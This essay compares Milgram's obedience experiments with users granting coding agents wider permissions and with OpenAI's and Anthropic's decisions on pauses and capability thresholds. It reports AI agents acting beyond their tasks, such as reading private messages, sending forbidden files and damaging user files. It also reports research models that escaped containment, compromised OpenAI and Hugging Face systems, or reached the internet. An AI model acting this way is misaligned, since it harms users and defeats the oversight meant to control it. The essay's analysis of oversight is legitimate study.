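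Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is probably part of the explanation, but the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users supervise more closely. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. A turn with automatic approval may also contain many more actions that nobody has checked. The news site The Decoder summarised the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five most common reasons clearly concerned danger.

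Selection could produce the rise from 20% to 40% without any user changing, which is also a problem with the break-off points in Milgram's heart-trouble version. Suppose 20% of new users always approve automatically and the rest never do. If the first group is about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the users who do. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

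Some users do report changing over time, though. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. Two interviewees said they had grown more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with particular agents or models.

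Even if every user had changed, the smooth curve wouldn't show that they had changed in small steps. Automatic approval is either on or off in a given session. If users each switched it on at a different time and left it on, the average would rise just as gradually. Finding out whether people move from single approvals to narrow rules and then to broad ones would require tracking individual users over time, and the published data are only averages.

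Users can also grant autonomy by giving agents longer tasks. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They then shortened somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic notes that the growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent seems to have earned this trust, although Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

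### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to turn down a proposal they have read.

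A better test is to plant a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline looks like the effect of repetition, as the testers' attention seems to have worn off. It isn't stepwise escalation, because their earlier prompts were routine, whereas Milgram's demands grew. Repetition can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of people approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing manual approval, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

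*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem closer to Milgram's small steps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent did earlier, so a person who judges each step by itself has no reason to refuse it.

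They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the prompt showed.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
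| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. In Gilbert's terms, the fuller prompts restored a qualitative breakpoint that the sequence had hidden. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, and people would probably be less alert in ordinary use, where nearly every request is harmless.

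People who can set permissions in advance do not always choose broad ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

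The second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only ten. This is a little like Milgram's free-choice version, where people who could pick the level mostly avoided the highest one. But when the agent asked for permission, they usually agreed. Only two of the 35 people in this group gave standing permission to read private data, yet the agent read private messages in 19 of the 35 sessions. This group accounted for 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% for the group that decided on everything as it came up.

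It is unclear why setting rules led to more approvals. Perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the danger. Yan also recruited part of the rule-setting group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully random. Choosing "ask" let people put off the decision, and someone who means to refuse later may not do so.

### How much does this resemble the laboratory?

| | Milgram's teacher | The user of a coding agent |
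|---|---|---|
| Does anyone insist? | Yes, the experimenter | No, but the prompts keep coming |
| Does the person gain by continuing? | No, the payment was his either way | Yes, the agent does useful work |
| Is harm visible? | Usually audible, from the learner's protests | Often only afterwards |
| Can the person take it back? | He can stop, but not undo a shock | The permission, yes; the agent's actions, usually |
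| Does one step say anything about the next? | Only through the learner's reactions | Yes, if the next action is similar |

The pressure on a coding agent's user comes from the agent's repeated interruptions, not from someone insisting that the work go on. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. In Milgram's experiments, a teacher had to refuse to continue to stop the experimenter's prods for good, whereas a user who wants to stop the prompts has to grant the agent more permission. Wider permission is therefore attractive even to someone who would readily defy an authority figure.

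Users also have an ordinary reason to widen permissions, which is that the agent gets more done. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Keener users may have adopted it first, so the true gain could be smaller. But any real gain weakens the analogy with Milgram, whose results needed a special explanation because people kept doing something they hated for no benefit. Someone who lets an agent edit files unsupervised may have decided that the time saved is worth the risk.

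The comparison is less comforting on the visibility of harm, because a deleted file gives no signal like the learner's pounding on the wall. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that users' handling of approvals had contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had switched the prompts off, and in 31, including a few of the same cases, they had approved a command whose effect the prompt did not explain, such as a routine-looking instruction to run a setup script. Because every report involves damage, we can't use them to estimate how risky either practice is. But they suggest that users often resemble the teachers in Milgram's remote version before the learner first pounded on the wall. All 40 of those teachers pressed the first 20 switches without refusing.

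Many users say they have limits of their own. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access to files, but 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. If they keep to these limits, they have qualitative breakpoints that a series of small requests should not wear down. It is hard to know whether they will. All 110 people Milgram asked about their own behaviour expected to disobey at some point, and Yan's participants granted far more than their rules had suggested.

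Users can withdraw a permission in seconds and refuse the next request without embarrassment, but they can't always undo what the agent has already done. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if such actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 actions would include at least one about 55% of the time. Withdrawing permission after a long task may therefore be too late to prevent an irreversible action.

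### When a machine gives the orders

An agent that asks for approval acts as a subordinate. Several experiments have reversed this by putting a machine in the role of Milgram's experimenter.

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used the shortened ten-switch procedure. A professor instructed one group of 20 people and a humanoid robot instructed another group of 20. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 in each group pressed all ten switches. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

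Although the results were identical, the groups were so small that the true obedience rate could be about 20 percentage points higher or lower for the robot than for the professor. We also can't tell whom people were obeying. They had come to a university for a scientific study, and scientists had put the robot there. Someone who pressed the switches out of loyalty to science, or because they felt they had agreed to take part, had the same reason to continue in both groups.

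*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of people obeyed a robot that told them to do a tedious task, while 75% obeyed a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. In earlier experiments, reported in *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), about half of the participants kept doing a tedious task on a robot's instructions after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's body and how autonomous it seemed made no detectable difference. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suspect that its perceived authority mattered more.

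In an experiment with 32 volunteers described by University of Toronto Engineering, a humanoid robot was less persuasive when it acted as an authority than when it acted as a peer. This may be the more useful result for AI agents, which mostly suggest and ask. *The robot made me do it* (Hanoch, 2020) also found that a robot's encouragement, without orders, could affect how much risk people took. Together, the robot studies suggest that people can be swayed by social pressure even when it comes from a machine. They are weak evidence about permission prompts, where the machine asks and the person can refuse without defying anyone.

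Some writers apply Milgram with the AI, rather than the user, as the obedient participant. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, put language models in the teacher's role. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* covers a study in which AI agents playing subordinates were more likely to follow unsafe requests from agents ranked above them. This work concerns whether an AI system will refuse a harmful instruction, not whether a person will refuse to give that system more freedom. People might be careless about what they permit an AI to do even if it reliably refuses to do harm.

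### Drift or learning?

A user who watches an agent make a good edit learns something about the agent, whereas each further shock taught Milgram's teachers little except that the learner was getting worse. Users may therefore widen an agent's permissions as a sensible response to experience, which I will call learning. They may also widen them without any relevant evidence, because the last step has come to seem normal or because they have stopped watching the agent, which I will call drift.

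Suppose an agent has made 50 file edits and the user has found nothing wrong with any of them. A simple way to estimate the chance that the next one fails is the rule of succession:

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

After 50 edits with no failures, the rule puts the chance that the next edit fails at 1/52, or about 2%. It assumes that every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start and that past edits are representative of future ones. If both assumptions hold, it is reasonable to stop approving edits one by one, particularly if mistakes are easy to undo.

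The same record gives less support for handing over a long task because, by the same reasoning, the chance that the next 50 edits will all succeed is 51/101, or about half.

The 50 edits give no direct support for letting the agent deploy software, which means releasing it to the people who use it. The user has seen no deployments, so the rule returns its starting assumption of 1/2. The user may be right to believe that an agent that edits well will also deploy well, but can't test that belief with the edits. The stakes also differ. At a 2% failure rate, the average repair time is about one second per edit if a bad edit takes a minute to undo, but 12 minutes per deployment if a bad deployment takes ten hours to repair, which is far longer than it takes to read a prompt.

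Drift can also corrupt the evidence that learning depends on. If the user stopped reading after the tenth edit, the other 40 edits count as successes only because nobody checked them. There are only ten real observations, so the estimate should be 1/12, or about 8%.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. These reviewers approved 28% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code became 22% less frequent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

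Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, because they think reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. This isn't convincing, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and someone with good evidence that a contributor is reliable should spend less time checking. They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence that better agents aren't the whole explanation. But each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

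Such a measure would help a great deal because it could reveal drift, in which approvals rise and more faults get through while the share of faulty changes stays the same. Companies could also plant harmless test faults at a constant rate over several months of real work and see whether users caught fewer of them over time. Anthropic's testers each faced only one planted command, within a single session.

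Permission histories could also help show whether users are learning from an agent's record or drifting toward more autonomy, if they recorded what went wrong before each change. If users are learning, they should tighten a permission after a failure, and a clean record of edits should loosen their rules for edits much more than their rules for deployment. If they are drifting, permissions would widen at about the same pace whatever the record, and would spread to kinds of action the user had never seen the agent attempt.

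None of this would show whether the small steps themselves matter. To test that, an experiment would have to give two groups of users the same evidence about an agent, such as 50 successful edits and five successful supervised deployments. One group would receive a series of requests for slightly wider permissions, ending with permission to deploy unsupervised. The other would receive only the last request. If the first group agreed to unsupervised deployment more often, the difference could not be due to what they knew about the agent.

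## How do AI companies decide on the next step?

A user can widen an agent's permissions alone and in seconds, but AI companies spend weeks or months on larger decisions, such as whether to keep training a model, let staff use it, release it, or use it to help develop its successor. Company leaders have formal authority over the staff who do this work, many of whom presumably believe in the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written down some stopping points in advance.

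Both companies had to make such decisions in public in autumn 2026. Most of the evidence comes from their own documents, from which we can learn more about how they justify their decisions than about how they made them.

### OpenAI stops, then starts again

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company now uses.

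OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an earlier incident of this kind, in which models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

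A model that gets out of its enclosure differs in kind from one that scores slightly higher on a test, so these incidents were qualitative breakpoints, though unplanned ones. Few of Milgram's teachers who ignored the learner's first demand stopped at a later one. OpenAI, however, paused again at the second incident, so carrying on after the first had not committed it to ignoring the next. It resumed both times. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", but we can't tell from them whether it would ever give up a step altogether.

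Reaching the "Critical" threshold changed the conditions for going ahead. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached this threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 11 September, OpenAI had launched the model with stronger safeguards, which was consistent with its rules. The Preparedness Framework it adopted in April 2025 requires sufficient safeguards for a "Critical" model during development as well as before release, but does not require the company to abandon the model.

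The September pause also led OpenAI to remove live internet access from frontier training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the system stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and that research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A fast halt is still useful only if someone is willing to order it. OpenAI repaired its procedure before continuing, whereas Milgram's experimenter responded to a teacher's objection by saying "Please continue" and left the procedure as it was.

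### Who can refuse at OpenAI?

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These are qualitative breakpoints set in advance, because each move exposes new people and systems to the model. Between the two reviews, a company can still make many gradual changes, such as giving more staff access to the model and giving the model more tools and longer tasks.

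Two other measures help fill these gaps. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes a mandatory evaluation before "broader internal deployment" of Astra, to check that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI then described a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as an "aspirational north star", but it has since introduced full safety cases.

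The value of these reviews depends on how often and for how long they hold a model back. If every model passed on schedule, the reviews would be no more of a barrier than the labels on Milgram's shock panel.

Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The advisers can object but can't block a model. Unlike Milgram's teachers, the leaders can refuse to go on without defying anyone, but they are also responsible for the company's commercial success, which makes refusing harder.

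Staff are in a position closer to that of the teacher in Milgram's experiments. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that employees had resigned and former researchers had issued warnings before Altman, the chief executive, told staff he was considering a coordinated pause with rival companies. The dissent may have influenced him, but so may the security incidents of the same weeks. In Milgram's version with rebelling peers, the two actors stayed in the room after they quit, whereas employees who resign no longer work beside the people who carry on.

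### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes it as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes the doubling or only expects it.

Somebody has to estimate whether a company has crossed such a line, because there is no audible signal like the learner's demand to be let out, which the teacher heard in Milgram's experiments. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August estimate. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, provided the outside check in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

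| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Best estimate just below 2, but "plausible we do exceed" it |
| By early November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Capabilities are improving at about twice the earlier pace |
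| 9 November | Anthropic's document on its model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expects |

Zinner points out that the last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But the sequence shows how much leeway a numerical threshold leaves. METR calculated that one indicator in the private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is 1.5% short of two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

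METR's own estimate is imprecise enough that a careful person could have placed Anthropic above or below the threshold in either August or November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

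In this case, METR comes closest to an authority who disagrees. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argued that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the threshold.

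When Milgram's two experimenters disagreed, one told the teacher to stop. METR did not tell Anthropic to stop, and had no power to. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so the dispute was over whether Anthropic had met the threshold, not whether it should continue. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which suggests that the scrutiny mattered. But the private August report already contained the same doubt, and Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

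Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers, which is a respectable reason but would also be convenient for the company. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted and describe what kind.

### What the threshold changed

METR calls this an early-warning threshold, and declaring it met did not commit Anthropic to a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, announced two changes on 30 November and presented them as voluntary. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to copy it, according to *Sam Altman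 Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

Anthropic's announcement on 10 November that it had met the threshold may have prompted these changes, or the company may have been planning them for months. Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

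A 14-day wait is short, even when added up over several generations of models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations would separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be smaller in either case, because the previous model could continue the research during each wait.

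Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and a "first small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow. This is also stepwise escalation, but of restraint. If the foot-in-the-door effect applies to companies, a company used to waiting 14 days may object less to waiting 60.

At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, the people who can refuse are mostly the people in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as leaving control with its founders, who could overrule the trust set up to protect its mission if they had the employees' support. He also concludes that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. According to Tom's Hardware, the company had said it would slow or pause only if rivals verifiably did the same. The delay in November therefore went a little further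 than its stated position.

### Limits that can move

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

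Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The score usually falls by small amounts as models improve, so a model that has just crossed a given limit may not be noticeably different from one just short of it.

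However, they would set the first limit at the point where people can no longer monitor what models do. Losing that ability is a change in kind, so it gives a company a reason to stop even if the last step was small. It is also safer to stop there than to wait for something to go wrong, because a model that nobody can monitor may give no sign of trouble. In Milgram's remote version, refusals became less common once the learner fell silent.

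Milgram's teachers continued by default and had to argue with the experimenter if they wanted to stop. The OpenAI proposal would reverse that default, so a company would stop unless someone made the case for continuing. This is probably the proposal's most valuable feature, provided that somebody other than the company judges the case.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, considers their proposal an elaborate way of saying that there are no limits.

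This goes too far, because a limit that moves only after someone demonstrates adequate safeguards would still constrain a company that couldn't demonstrate them. But Milgram's results partly support the worry behind it. When the learner agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted, the experimenter overrode that condition, and obedience did not clearly fall. An agreed stopping point seems to offer little protection if the person running the procedure can waive it.

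Tying the limits to human ability creates another problem. If people become more capable mainly because they use AI, the limits could rise along with the abilities of the systems they are supposed to restrain. A company could avoid this by measuring people without AI assistance, but that would make the limits much tighter.

EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports Altman as saying that he and Brockman differ on the risks and the safeguards, although both think it would be a "terrible idea" to give AI control. Their disagreement would matter most if either of them could stop the work alone, but the published proposal gives neither that power. No company has yet reached one of the proposal's limits, so nobody can say whether reaching one would change what the company did.

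### Is it safer to go gradually?

OpenAI has long defended releasing models in stages, and OpenAI (2025) names "iterative deployment" among the foundations of its safety framework. It argues that people learn things from using a system that they can't learn from thinking about it, and that smaller steps make mistakes smaller and leave time to adapt. OpenAI also wants governments to write rules in stages, starting with safeguards that everyone accepts and strengthening them as they gain experience. Lehane adds that each generation of AI can help researchers make the next one safer.

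Defenders can cite the Hugging Face incident as a good example, because OpenAI discovered in a test that its containment was too weak and used what it learned to argue for stricter standards. Critics can cite it too, because another model reached the internet within weeks of the company's promise to strengthen its controls.

Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 would not make the driver safe, that Amodei's actual offer is more like 85, and that the only sensible thing is to stop the car. The analogy assumes that the driver gets no warning before going over the edge. If smaller failures usually come before serious ones, slowing down gives developers time to react. There have been smaller failures so far, but this doesn't establish that a survivable one will always come before the worst.

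The other criticism is that each step resets what seems normal. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes something similar. When AI systems began to pass for human in conversation, an old milestone known as the Turing test, many at the company found it "a little strange how much daily life just kept going". That calm could mean that people had stopped being alarmed by something that ought to alarm them, as a critic would say, or that they had adapted and nothing terrible had happened, as a defender would say.

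A written threshold with a fixed baseline makes it harder for standards to slip unnoticed. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If it had compared each quarter with the one before, a pace that doubled once and then held steady would soon have looked like no acceleration. The fixed baseline kept the doubling visible, but how to respond was still up to Anthropic.

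Critics can't rely on Milgram to show that small steps reset people's standards, because neither the points at which his participants stopped nor the Polish single-shock experiment established that the steps changed anyone. The harmless start and even voltage increases in Milgram's experiment are a reason to take the criticism seriously, but little more.

The experiments are more troubling for those who defend expanding AI autonomy in steps. Gradual escalation gave Milgram's teachers evidence at each step. In the heart-trouble version, most of those who heard the learner demand to be let out pressed the next switch anyway. They had the information a cautious person would want, but did not act on it while the experimenter was telling them to continue. Far more people stopped when another authority or two colleagues openly refused. If AI companies resemble the laboratory in this respect, the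 evidence from each step will protect people only when someone willing to act on it has the standing to do so.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is time. A teacher had only seconds to decide on each shock, while OpenAI paused for 11 days and METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. Haste and embarrassment can't explain what the companies did the way they might explain a teacher's next shock. But a company can use months of deliberation to build a case for what it already wanted to do.

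When a decision involves many people, more of them might object, but more can also regard the decision as somebody else's. Nearly all of Milgram's participants continued when somebody else worked the switches. Most employees of an AI company are in a similar position, since very few of them decide whether to train or release a model. A shared mission could make them more or less likely to object. Engaged followership would predict that someone who believes the project is worth its drawbacks may continue despite misgivings. But both companies say that safety is part of the mission, so an employee who calls for a halt can also claim to be serving it.

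Unlike Milgram's teachers, AI companies have competitors. If one company stops, its rivals may carry on and the world may be no safer, which is why both companies want common rules. This argument is much better than the experimenter's "You have no other choice" because it may be true. But a company acting alone still has a choice, as OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay show. Investors don't necessarily punish caution, either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay and the waiting period, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

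Rivalry makes it easy for each company to wait for the others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies commonly include conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policies. A company under pressure can therefore change its stopping point before reaching it. Lehane concedes that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory ones. A regulator with the power to refuse would be a kind of second authority that neither company now faces.

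Finally, the leaders of an AI company don't know what their next model will do, whereas Milgram's experimenter was following a script. He could stay calm because he knew that the learner was unhurt and that the protests would come at the same voltages in every session. The leaders may be right to continue, unlike Milgram's teachers, who were wrong to continue given what they believed. But the leaders have no guarantee of a clear warning like the learner's protest at the tenth switch, and the first unmistakable one could come too late for stopping to help.
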